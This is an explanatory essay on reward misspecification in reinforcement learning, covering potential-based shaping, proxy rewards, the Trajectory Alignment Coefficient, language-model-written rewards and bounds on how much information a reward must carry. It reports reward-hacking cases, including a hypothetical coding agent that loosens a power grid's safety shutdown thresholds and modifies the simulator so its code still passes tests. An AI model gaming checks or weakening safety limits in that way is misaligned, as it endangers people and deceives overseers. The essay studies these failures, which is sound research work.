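By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would allow 2,000 times as many crashes as that driver has. The comparison is somewhat unfair because one of the rewards came from a paper about a racing video game, and because the calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training. The papers were also reinforcement learning research, so the results are weak evidence about the cars that companies run on public roads. But they show how easily a published reward can get an obvious comparison wrong.

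One reason to keep crash penalties low is that an agent that has not yet learned to drive will crash often, and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem and should not change how the task is defined. A designer can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

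All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues used trial and error. This probably hides some of the worst faults, since a designer who sees an agent driving in circles will change the reward. The remaining errors are those the training runs did not reveal.

### When extra reward is safe

Designers use reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way, because an agent rewarded only at its destination may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. But the agent may learn to collect these intermediate rewards instead of reaching the destination, as the boat in the lagoon learned to hit targets instead of finishing.

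In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this with potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an endless run, the added terms have a discounted sum of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

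The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the run started and not on what the agent did.

In Hungry Thirsty, for example, a designer could set the potential to 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.99 when it quenches its thirst, loses 1 when it becomes thirsty, and loses 0.01 for each step it stays not thirsty. If it starts out not thirsty and drinks forever, its discounted total is −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. Every other policy from that start has the same total, because −Φ(s₀) is −1 for all of them. The hint encourages the agent to drink when it is thirsty but, unlike a flat 0.3 per step, does not make it worthwhile to stay at the water.

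Muslimani and colleagues prove that this kind of shaping preserves the order of any two policies, not just which one is best, if both start from the same distribution of states. If the starting distributions differ, some potential can reverse the order. The proof also assumes that runs never end. If a run stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, so the designer has to set the potential to 0 wherever a run can end.

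Potential-based shaping leaves every comparison unchanged, so it can neither introduce nor repair a mismatch between reward and task. Few designers seem to use it. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the driving papers that shaped their rewards, and none separated the hints from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that the hints would leave comparisons unchanged.

### Wrong proxies and more capable agents

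Some rewards fail because they measure the wrong thing. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted such errors into three kinds and illustrated them with a traffic system whose true aims are short commutes and little acceleration:

- Misweighting: the reward covers the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative weights, such as too small a penalty for acceleration.
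- Ontological error: the reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as the average speed of cars in place of commuting time.
- Scope error: the reward covers only part of the relevant area, such as speeds on the highways but not on local streets.

Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments (traffic, COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). They trained agents of different abilities, mostly by varying the size of the neural network. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward. This happened with three of the four ontological errors, one of the four misweightings and the only scope error. These counts are too small to rank the three kinds of error by danger.

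One of the ontological errors involved cars merging onto a highway from a ramp. The proxy was the average speed of all cars, while the true reward depended on commuting time. Agents with small networks learned to merge smoothly. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the people on the ramp never finished their commute.

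In four of the five cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size. A designer who had tested the reward on smaller agents would have had little warning. Most of the proxies were also positively correlated with the true reward, so they did not look bad.

A bad proxy reward can seem better than it is when the agent is too weak to find the policy that the reward favours. More capable agents did not always do worse, however. When Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in Riverraid for surviving without shooting, larger networks survived longer and also scored more points.

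The agents in these older experiments were small networks that learned a single simulated task, so the results explain how a bad proxy can suddenly do harm but do not show how often this happens with current systems. The researchers could also calculate the true reward in every case, so a better reward was available to them, whereas a real city may have no way to measure the true reward.

### Checking a reward against a person's rankings

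Knox and colleagues' check on preferences compares two trajectories at a time. Muslimani and colleagues turned this idea into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks some trajectories, and the designer's reward ranks the same ones by their return. With no ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q)/(P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. Ties make the denominator slightly more complicated. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the designer can calculate it without training an agent. Policies with random outcomes can go into the ranking as well.

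The toy driving reward ranks a successful trip first, then the policy that crashes on 10 percent of trips, then parking, and then a guaranteed crash. Most people would put parking above the risky policy. The two rankings differ on that pair and match on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When participants saw only the rewards, they picked the one that produced better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95 percent when they also had a chart of where the rankings differed. Their average rating of mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale.

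The study's conditions favoured the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success. Participants also only had to choose between two rewards, which is much easier than writing one.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 other practitioners a harder task. They had to choose the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. One of the researchers had already picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to these landings, and six also saw the coefficient.

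Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The simulator's default reward, which uses the same eight features, achieved 100 percent. The 20 percent average for the group without the coefficient has a standard error of 20 points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked every time and the other four never did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but it rests on only 11 people.

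The coefficient also saved participants little work. Those who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not. The better feedback helped people choose rewards, but many still chose one that was much worse than another that was available.

### Deriving the terms from objectives

Tuning the weights helps only if the reward has the right terms. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure for finding them. The designer lists what the task should achieve and asks why each item matters until the answers reach basic objectives. For example, drivers avoid traffic and road works because they want to save time, so "minimise time" replaces both. The designer then picks a measurable quantity for each basic objective, such as the duration of a trip in seconds.

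Many of these quantities overlap, which is the redundancy that Knox and colleagues warn about. To address this, the next step is to draw a diagram of which quantities affect which others and assign each one a measurement cost. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set that accounts for everything on the list.

To set the weights, the designer answers questions about invented pairs of outcomes, such as whether a trip that is ten minutes shorter is worth an extra five dollars. Each answer rules out a large share of the remaining combinations of weights, so the number of questions grows only modestly with the number of terms and the precision required. Later questions never revisit earlier answers, so one careless answer can permanently exclude the right weights.

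Shi and Knox have not yet tested the procedure on users, and it assumes that measurable quantities can capture each objective and that a weighted sum is the right way to combine them. The first assumption can be hard to satisfy. For example, they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as a measure for avoiding collisions. But a car that brakes hard to avoid a child also has a high peak, so a designer could follow the procedure faithfully and still make an ontological error.

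### Letting a language model write the reward

Language models now do much of this trial and error. In Eureka, a system from 2024, a model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent on each reward, keeps the reward whose agent performs best, and gives the model a summary of the results so it can write improved versions.

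*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a round of Eureka in which a model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the success rates of the resulting agents ranged from 0 to 89 percent.

Language models also make the kinds of mistakes people make when they design rewards. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which a robot hand had to open a pair of scissors. A language model rewarded the hand for how far open the scissors were, and the agent learned to hold them slightly open and collect reward without finishing the task. In another task, which involved lifting a pot with two hands, a model rewarded the pot's upward speed. This signal was so erratic that training collapsed, even though upward speed seems relevant to lifting.

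To avoid such terms, Yang and colleagues trained agents under many weightings and used the results to estimate which terms contribute to success. They then told the language model to leave out the others. Without further revision, the rewards it wrote for new tasks performed as well as those from systems that revise repeatedly. The method still needs a correct measure of success to identify which terms contribute.

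*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing systems of this kind. Its researchers took 30 design choices, some from published systems and some of their own, and tested the effect of switching each one on. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final version;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
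- judging rewards by whether the agent succeeded at the task;
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work.

The researchers combined a few simple choices to build two systems that scored higher overall than nearly all of the published systems they tested. Searching for rewards more carefully does improve scores on the benchmark.

However, higher scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated how well they completed the task and how natural they looked. For a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl, 9 of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, the one that comes with the simulator, but the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place.

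This evidence comes from only two raters, and it has other limits. The raters gave the humanoid the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of their 73 ratings, so nearly all the policies looked unnatural, whatever their reward. The result therefore does not show that a higher reward made the movement worse. The raters also agreed less about naturalness than about completion, and people may disagree about whether an odd gait matters if the robot gets where it is going.

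In one simulation, a care robot's policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on another reward in the same simulator, which was meant to reflect human preferences. The search had therefore been using the wrong reward, even though one that would have revealed the problem was available.

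Automating the search moves the designer's error from the reward to the measure that selects between rewards. Instead of a numerical score, some systems use a model that processes videos, but it cannot easily detect forces or speeds. In the BIRD study, the model's ratings differed most from the benchmark score for the best policies, which a search most needs to tell apart.

### The loss that every reward shares

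All these methods help someone choose from the rewards the state allows, so they can reduce only the design gap. Checks can expose a crash penalty that is too small, potentials can make hints harmless, and rankings can guide the choice of weights. But neither a more careful person nor a language model with unlimited computing power can reduce the expressibility gap, because every Markov reward over that state has it.

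The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient shows this in the task of using each of two actions once. Alice cares about four comparisons there, and any Markov reward orders as many of them correctly as incorrectly, so P and Q are always equal. The coefficient stays at 0 however often she adjusts the reward, unless the reward makes all four policies equal, in which case the coefficient is undefined.

The studies of careful design mostly assume that a reward can express the task. Booth and colleagues chose a task with a known Markov reward and note that not every measure of success has one. In the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues assume that the eight features are sufficient for the task. The results show how well people choose when a good reward is available but offer no evidence that care helps when none is.

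A careful designer may notice an omission that she cannot correct by changing the reward alone. Knox and colleagues point out that a driving reward may omit passenger comfort, which suffers when acceleration changes suddenly. Suppose the state contains the car's position and speed, the action sets its acceleration, and the designer decides to penalise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. To calculate jerk, she needs the acceleration from the previous step, which is in neither the state nor the action. Changing the reward's weights cannot supply it, so she has to change what the state records.

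## Can a task be expressible in principle and still too costly to specify?

No suitable reward existed for the designer who wanted to penalise jerk until she changed the state. In other cases a suitable reward exists, but even a careful designer could not realistically find it. It can be too hard to compute the reward from a task someone has already stated, or to state the task in the first place.

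### Computing a reward from a stated task

Computing the reward is usually the easy part. Abel and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.3) that in any finite environment, an algorithm can find a matching reward, or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so each comparison Alice requires is a linear inequality, and standard methods solve large systems of these quickly. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to make these score higher than their unacceptable neighbours, which differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Any series of one-state improvements from an unacceptable policy to the optimum must pass through one of these neighbours, so the other unacceptable policies rank lower automatically.

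This speed depends on letting rewards take any numerical value. Theorem 4.5 shows that the problem is NP-hard when rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward design problem. The agent makes one choice, and each action leads at random to one of several final states with a reward of 0 or 1. Every yes-or-no variable in the puzzle has a "true" state and a "false" state, and one action leads to each of them half the time. Alice ranks this action strictly between an action that always earns 0 and one that always earns 1, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. The clause "at least one of u, v and w is true" becomes an action that leads to their three "true" states with equal probability, and Alice ranks it above the action that always earns 0. Finding a reward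 that fits the whole ranking therefore solves the puzzle.

If Alice may use other numbers, the difficulty disappears, because a reward of 0.5 for every "true" and "false" state satisfies the entire ranking. Designers often use 0 and 1 for simplicity but seldom have to, so the difficulty in Theorem 4.5 rarely makes a bad reward unavoidable.

A larger difficulty is that "the size of the problem" includes the length of Alice's own statement of the task. A full ranking covers every deterministic policy, and with three actions and twenty states there are about 3.5 billion of these. Alice could never write a list that long, and the algorithm is fast only relative to the list's length.

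### How many bits the designer must supply

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information it takes to specify what one wants. In its model, the designer has a true reward that gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. This reward is too complex to write out, so she sends the agent a k-bit message, such as a program or a set of human judgements, and the agent builds a proxy reward from it. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

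Mutual information measures how much information the proxy provides about the true reward. Suppose exactly one of eight equally likely doors is safe. Identifying it takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish eight cases. A one-bit message can indicate whether the safe door is among the first four. A proxy that rewards those four doors equally leaves four possibilities, or two bits of uncertainty, so its mutual information with the true reward is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

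The proxy can depend on the true reward only through the message, and a message of k bits carries at most k bits of information. Therefore

k ≥ I(true reward; proxy reward),

where I stands for mutual information. The main theorem gives a minimum for the right-hand side if the agent is to perform safely. It has four conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.
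- The agent then knows the environment and maximises the proxy perfectly.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning one reveals nothing about another.
- The true reward is independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

Under these conditions,

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q).

Here p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could produce the most attainable outcome if it tried. V is the lowest expected true reward that counts as safe. The number q is slightly above the expected true reward the agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. D measures the information needed to raise performance from q to V and equals V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)).

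Suppose that outcomes are worth either 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe), that one in 1,000 is safe, and that the designer wants a safe result half the time. Here q can be 0.001, and D(0.5, 0.001) is about 4 bits. Now suppose that the outcomes are split at random into a million groups and that only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so her proxy has to favour safe outcomes across the groups, which takes at least 4 million bits, or about half a megabyte.

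A designer could supply half a megabyte of information, so the bound makes specification impractical only with more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that such numbers are realistic for an agent that maintains a company's software. Each outcome is then a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of these histories. But D depends on the number of bits needed to find some safe history, which can be far fewer than the number needed to write one out. If one history in 1,000 were safe, ten bits would be enough to find one. The estimate therefore holds only if safe histories are extremely rare.

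If the message specifying the reward is too short, the expected true reward falls below the safe level, and an agent that knew nothing about its environment would have done at least as well. An untrained robot just falls over, but a superintelligent one that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world. In a more ordinary example, a coding agent manages a power grid, and its reward is based on the number of outages and passed simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could fix either flaw after seeing it, but there may be too many possible flaws to list in advance.

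### Preferences with a pattern

The condition most open to doubt is that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this condition, the true reward is a random table with no shorter description, whereas the instruction "keep the power on" determines the value of a vast number of outcomes in four words.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes belong to known clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that clustering helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

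The bound in the example above depends heavily on that argument. Take a cluster of a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If either all or none of them are attainable, the bound stays at 4 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and the bound drops to about 6 bits. The theorem proves that a task can have a correct reward that nobody could specify in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that running a power grid is such a task.

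*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting errors. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people rate as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about just one state can be catastrophic, because the error may give the worst state the highest score. In the paper's example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, and they crash if both turn. The proxy matches people's ratings for three of the four settings, including 0.9 for the best one, but scores the crash at 1.0. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so a proxy with one such error would pass a test that tolerates one error in a million. This does not show that training is likely to produce such a proxy. A proxy based on a general rule against collisions would score every crash correctly.

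The 2025 paper *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* models alignment as agents exchanging messages until they agree. They can reach agreement with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but the amount of communication needed can grow exponentially with the size of the task space and the number of tasks and agents.

### Limiting the agent instead of perfecting the reward

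Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by choosing at random among policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment. It then shifts probability towards policies with a high proxy reward by multiplying each policy's probability by e^(λ × proxy value) and rescaling, where λ is the optimisation pressure.

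In an invented example with 1,000 policies, 500 are good, each with a true value of 0.6 and a proxy value of 1. Another 499 are mediocre, each with a true value of 0.4 and a proxy value of 0. The last is a disaster, with a true value of −1 but a proxy value of 2.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average proxy value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
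| 10 | 1.98 | −0.96 |

Moderate pressure moves the agent from mediocre policies to good ones, but strong pressure leads it to the disaster. A designer who saw only the proxy values would keep increasing λ.

The theorem guarantees that for any limit on the information in the proxy, some proxy and some positive λ beat the starting point, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof takes as its proxy a faint copy of the true reward mixed with noise, and shows that the first small increase in pressure helps. It does not establish the size of the gain or where to stop. In practice, developers limit pressure by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by ending training early. Cross and colleagues also favour limits, such as having the agent choose at random from the best few percent of actions instead of taking the best one.

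Whether a drop from 0.50 to 0.23 is a catastrophe depends on how much there was to lose. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy propose a scale whose upper end is the value if nobody deploys the agent and whose lower end is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, these might be a growing city and a random jumble of blocks. In a small grid example the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit. An early version of the March paper set the lower end at the value achieved by a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal. They now reject that choice as "problematic" because it depends on what such an agent would happen to do in a given environment.

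### Preferences nobody has had time to state

The November paper also names the difficulty behind these results. A designer may be unsure how her environment works because she lacks facts, which is empirical uncertainty, or because she has all the facts but has not yet turned them into a program, which Marklund and colleagues call specification uncertainty. They treat a designer's uncertainty about her own true reward as entirely specification uncertainty, because they assume she could state her preferences exactly given enough time.

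The November paper assumes that a reward on states and a discount factor can represent the designer's preferences, so a matching Markov reward always exists. The expressibility gap d* is therefore 0, and any shortfall belongs to the design gap. But if Alice wants Bob to keep moving in one direction and the state records only his position, no reward of this kind matches her preferences, and extra time would not help her find one.

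The March model can express somewhat more tasks. Its outcomes can be entire histories, so a reward over outcomes can express "use each action once", which no Markov reward could do in the two-choice task. But the model still scores a policy by its average over outcomes, and some goals cannot be expressed that way. For example, the designer described earlier wants to maximise the lower of two expected returns, where action A earns only the first reward and action B only the second. She prefers flipping a coin once and then repeating A or B forever to committing to either action from the start. But the coin flip's average score must lie between the scores of "always A" and "always B", so it cannot be higher than both.

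### One task in several environments

Uncertainty about the environment can also make a reward too hard to specify. A task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both, as in the earlier example where actions have opposite effects. Abel and colleagues use that example to prove the general point (Theorem 4.7), but the example works only for rewards that do not depend on the action.

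Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for more general rewards, and one is easy to construct. A robot goes to one of two rooms, takes a single action there and stops. Alice ranks policies by the number of rooms in which they choose the right action, so being right only in room 1 is as good as being right only in room 2. If the robot visits both rooms equally often, the right action must earn the same bonus over the wrong one in each room. If it goes to room 1 nine times out of ten, the bonus in room 2 must be nine times as large. No single reward based on the state, action and next state can work in both cases.

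Proposition 4.6 shows that Alice can pool the inequalities from all the environments and, in polynomial time, either find a common reward or determine that none exists. If none exists, she has to find out which environment Bob will face or write a separate reward for each. Her failure to find a common reward is then not a designer error, though writing a wrong reward for one known environment would be.

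### Is an unaffordable reward a designer error?

Lawyers and economists have long studied a similar problem. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such gaps with gaps in rewards. Some result from bad drafting, but others arise because nobody can foresee every circumstance, or because covering them all would cost too much. The paper calls reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models.

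By the counterfactual used so far, an unaffordable reward is a designer error, since a matching Markov reward exists. It would be unfair to blame the designer for it, though, so it helps to divide the design gap once more. Let d_b be the smallest shortfall that any designer could reach within a budget b of time or information. Then, for a designer who keeps to that budget,

d(R_w) = d* + [d_b − d*] + [d(R_w) − d_b].

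In the eight-door example, the shortfall is the chance of choosing an unsafe door. Three bits would identify the safe one, so d* is 0. With a budget of one bit, the best message leaves four candidates and a shortfall of 0.75. If the designer uses her bit to describe the colour of the doors, which is unrelated to safety, the shortfall is 0.875. Her mistake accounts for 0.125 of this, and the one-bit budget accounts for the other 0.75.

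More care within the same budget can recover only the 0.125, so the whole shortfall should not be called the designer's error. Calling it all inexpressible is also misleading, because that excuses her even for the part she could have recovered and suggests that she needs a richer state. A richer state does not by itself shorten the message, and it may give her more situations to score. A larger budget would help, as would a way to specify the task with less information.

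A designer can specify less if she doesn't fix the reward in advance. In the example with a million groups of outcomes, she needed 4 million bits because she had to prepare for every group. If she could wait to learn which group was attainable, about 4 bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare planned revisions of a reward to renegotiating a contract. Both approaches depend on correcting the reward before the agent does serious harm.

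A designer who cannot practically specify a complete reward still decides how strongly the agent will optimise the incomplete one, and whether to release the agent before more information is available. She can fairly be blamed for those decisions even when she could not practically have specified a better reward.

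## How can one tell which source produced a bad reward?

Diagnosing an agent's bad behaviour takes three comparisons, because the behaviour alone does not show its cause. The first compares the agent's behaviour with the best behaviour under its reward, the second compares the task with the rewards that the state allows, and the third compares the written reward with the best of those. The order matters because an agent that has not learned to maximise its reward provides little evidence about that reward. The eight checks from the driving research can expose a faulty reward, but they do not establish whether a better one existed.

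### Did the agent maximise its reward?

In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) describes a gridworld for students in which two different faults produce the same behaviour. The agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and should reach the opposite corner, eight steps away, which gives 10 points. It loses 0.1 points for every step before that. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the run and normally give −10 points. Jueng changed the pit reward to +5, then to +20, and trained ten agents on each version with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. In both versions, all ten agents learned to walk into a pit.

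The grid is small enough to calculate what they should have done. With γ = 0.95 and a pit reward of P, the two routes are worth

V(goal) = 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

V(pit) = 0.95³ × P − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857P − 0.285.

The pit route and the goal route are equally good when a pit is worth 7.774. When a pit is worth 20, the pit route has a value of 16.86, so the agents were right to take it and the reward was wrong. When a pit is worth 5, the pit route has a value of only 4.0, so the best policy still goes to the goal. Below the threshold, the agents failed because the pits were closer and ended the run, so they rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng admits first misreading this case as an agent exploiting a bad reward.

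The +5 reward is free of design mistakes only by the standard that the best policy should be acceptable. With this reward, wandering forever is worth −2 and falling into a pit is worth 4.0. If the designer wants the full ranking of policies to be right, and would rather the agent wander than fall, then this reward is a mistake too.

Nobody can calculate the optimum for a large problem, but a designer can look for a policy that does the task properly, such as a hand-written program or a human demonstration, and calculate its return under the written reward. If this policy gets a higher return than the trained agent, training has failed, though the reward may also be wrong. If the agent gets a higher return than every good policy anyone can find, the problem is more likely the reward than the training. For example, the circling boat in CoastRunners outscored human players.

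Çağatan and Zhao trained language models on several safety gridworlds and blame the failures on too little exploration. They say a model that can read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward and never tries anything else. Models with 14 billion parameters did this as much as those with 1.5 billion. Too little exploration may explain the failure on a grid where the models never found the safe path around a penalised tile, but it does not explain the boat race, where the reward levelled off at about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0. In a 50-step run, neither the two-cell loop nor full laps can earn more than 25, so a model that explored more would have found nothing that earned more than the loop.

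### An algorithm for small problems

Once poor training is ruled out, the next step is to find out whether any Markov reward could have expressed the task. For small problems, Abel and colleagues give a procedure, their Algorithm 1, that settles this. It takes a description of the environment, including the discount factor and the starting state, and a list of acceptable policies. It then works as follows:

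1. List the fringe, which is every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, calculate the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. For action a in state s, this is the sum over time steps t of γᵗ × the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t.
3. Write each policy's value as the sum of these visits multiplied by the unknown rewards.
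4. Require all acceptable policies to have equal values, and require each fringe policy to fall short of them by at least ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

Step 5 is a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. The rewards must stay within a fixed range, because otherwise doubling them all would double ε. Constraints on the fringe are enough, because the other unacceptable policies then automatically rank lower.

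The task of using each of two actions once is small enough to do by hand. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21. Changing either choice in either of them gives 11 or 22, so these two make up the fringe. With γ = 0.9, the visits are:

| Policy | Action 1 at first choice | Action 2 at first choice | Action 1 at second choice | Action 2 at second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
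| 21 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The constraints are V(12) = V(21), V(11) + ε ≤ V(12) and V(22) + ε ≤ V(12). Adding the last two gives

V(11) + V(22) + 2ε ≤ 2V(12) = V(12) + V(21).

But V(11) + V(22) always equals V(12) + V(21), as in the earlier proof, so 2ε ≤ 0. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

Now suppose that only 12 is acceptable. The fringe is the same, but the constraints no longer conflict. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the largest ε is 0.9, and one solution is Alice's earlier reward, which gives a point for taking action 1 first and a point for taking action 2 second. Policy 21 is not in the fringe, so no constraint in the program involves it, but it still ranks last.

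The algorithm can fail to find a reward because of the standard it applies, not because of the task. As printed, it uses the strict standard, which requires all acceptable policies to tie. It therefore finds no reward when 22 is the only unacceptable policy, although one exists under the lenient standard. Before concluding that the state is the problem, a designer who does not need the ties should drop them from step 4 and require only that each acceptable policy beat each fringe policy.

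Abel and colleagues also used the algorithm on a textbook 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, where the agent slips sideways 35 percent of the time. Their two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. In cells beside the fire, they moved in a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. The algorithm returned a reward, and over 50 runs Q-learning quickly learned one of the two policies from it. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learned policies differed slightly from both. Because the algorithm had found a matching reward, a designer who wanted this degree of caution but wrote the usual reward would have made a designer error.

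The algorithm needs a finite environment whose transition probabilities the designer knows, and a task that she has written out as a list of deterministic policies. Few real projects meet these conditions. Even when the algorithm finds a reward, an agent may not learn well from it, because the analysis does not cover the learning process.

### Two behaviours with the same visits

Step 3 also provides a test that doesn't require a list of policies. Two behaviours with the same visits to every state and action have the same value under every Markov reward. If the designer prefers one to the other, no Markov reward can express her preference. This holds even for rewards that depend on the next state, because in a given environment the current state and action determine how likely each next state is.

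Suppose the task is to go all the way round an obstacle in either direction, and the agent starts in a random cell of the ring around it. One agent tosses a coin at the start to choose a direction and keeps going that way. Another tosses a coin before every step. At every step, both agents are equally likely to be in any cell and equally likely to move either way. Any reward that depends only on position and move therefore gives them the same value, however many cells the ring has, even though the first agent always circles the obstacle and the second mostly goes back and forth.

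Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, provide a general way to build such pairs. Start with any policy that uses memory, and record its discounted visits. Then define a policy without memory that takes action a in state s with probability

(visits to s in which the policy takes a) / (all visits to s).

They prove that with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, this policy always has the same discounted visits as the original. Their example has one state and two actions, one that continues and one that ends the run. In the same setup, a robot can ring a doorbell or leave, and it should ring exactly once. With γ = 0.9, a robot that remembers whether it has rung makes 1 discounted ring and 0.9 discounted departures, out of 1.9 visits. The matching robot without memory rings with a probability of 1/1.9, or about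 53 percent, each time. It has the same discounted visits, so no reward over this single state can favour the first robot, even though the second rings exactly once only 25 percent of the time and leaves without ringing 47 percent of the time.

Visits estimated from the logs of real runs will never match exactly. But if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the difference in value between two behaviours is at most the sum of the absolute differences in their visits, so if their visits nearly match, a reward can separate them only slightly.

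Failing to find a pair does not prove that a reward can express the task. In the two-action task, all four rows of the table are different, so no two of the listed policies form a pair, yet no reward expresses the task. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a task consistent if no acceptable policy has the same visits as an unacceptable one. The two-action task is consistent, so consistency does not guarantee that a reward can express a task.

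Miura also gives a sufficient condition, at least for finite lists of good and bad policies. Some reward puts every good policy at or above a threshold and every bad one below it if and only if no weighted average of the good policies' visits equals a weighted average of the bad ones'. In the table, the average of 12 and 21 and the average of 11 and 22 are both (0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.45). Miura gives no algorithm for finding such averages, but for short lists another small linear program can find them.

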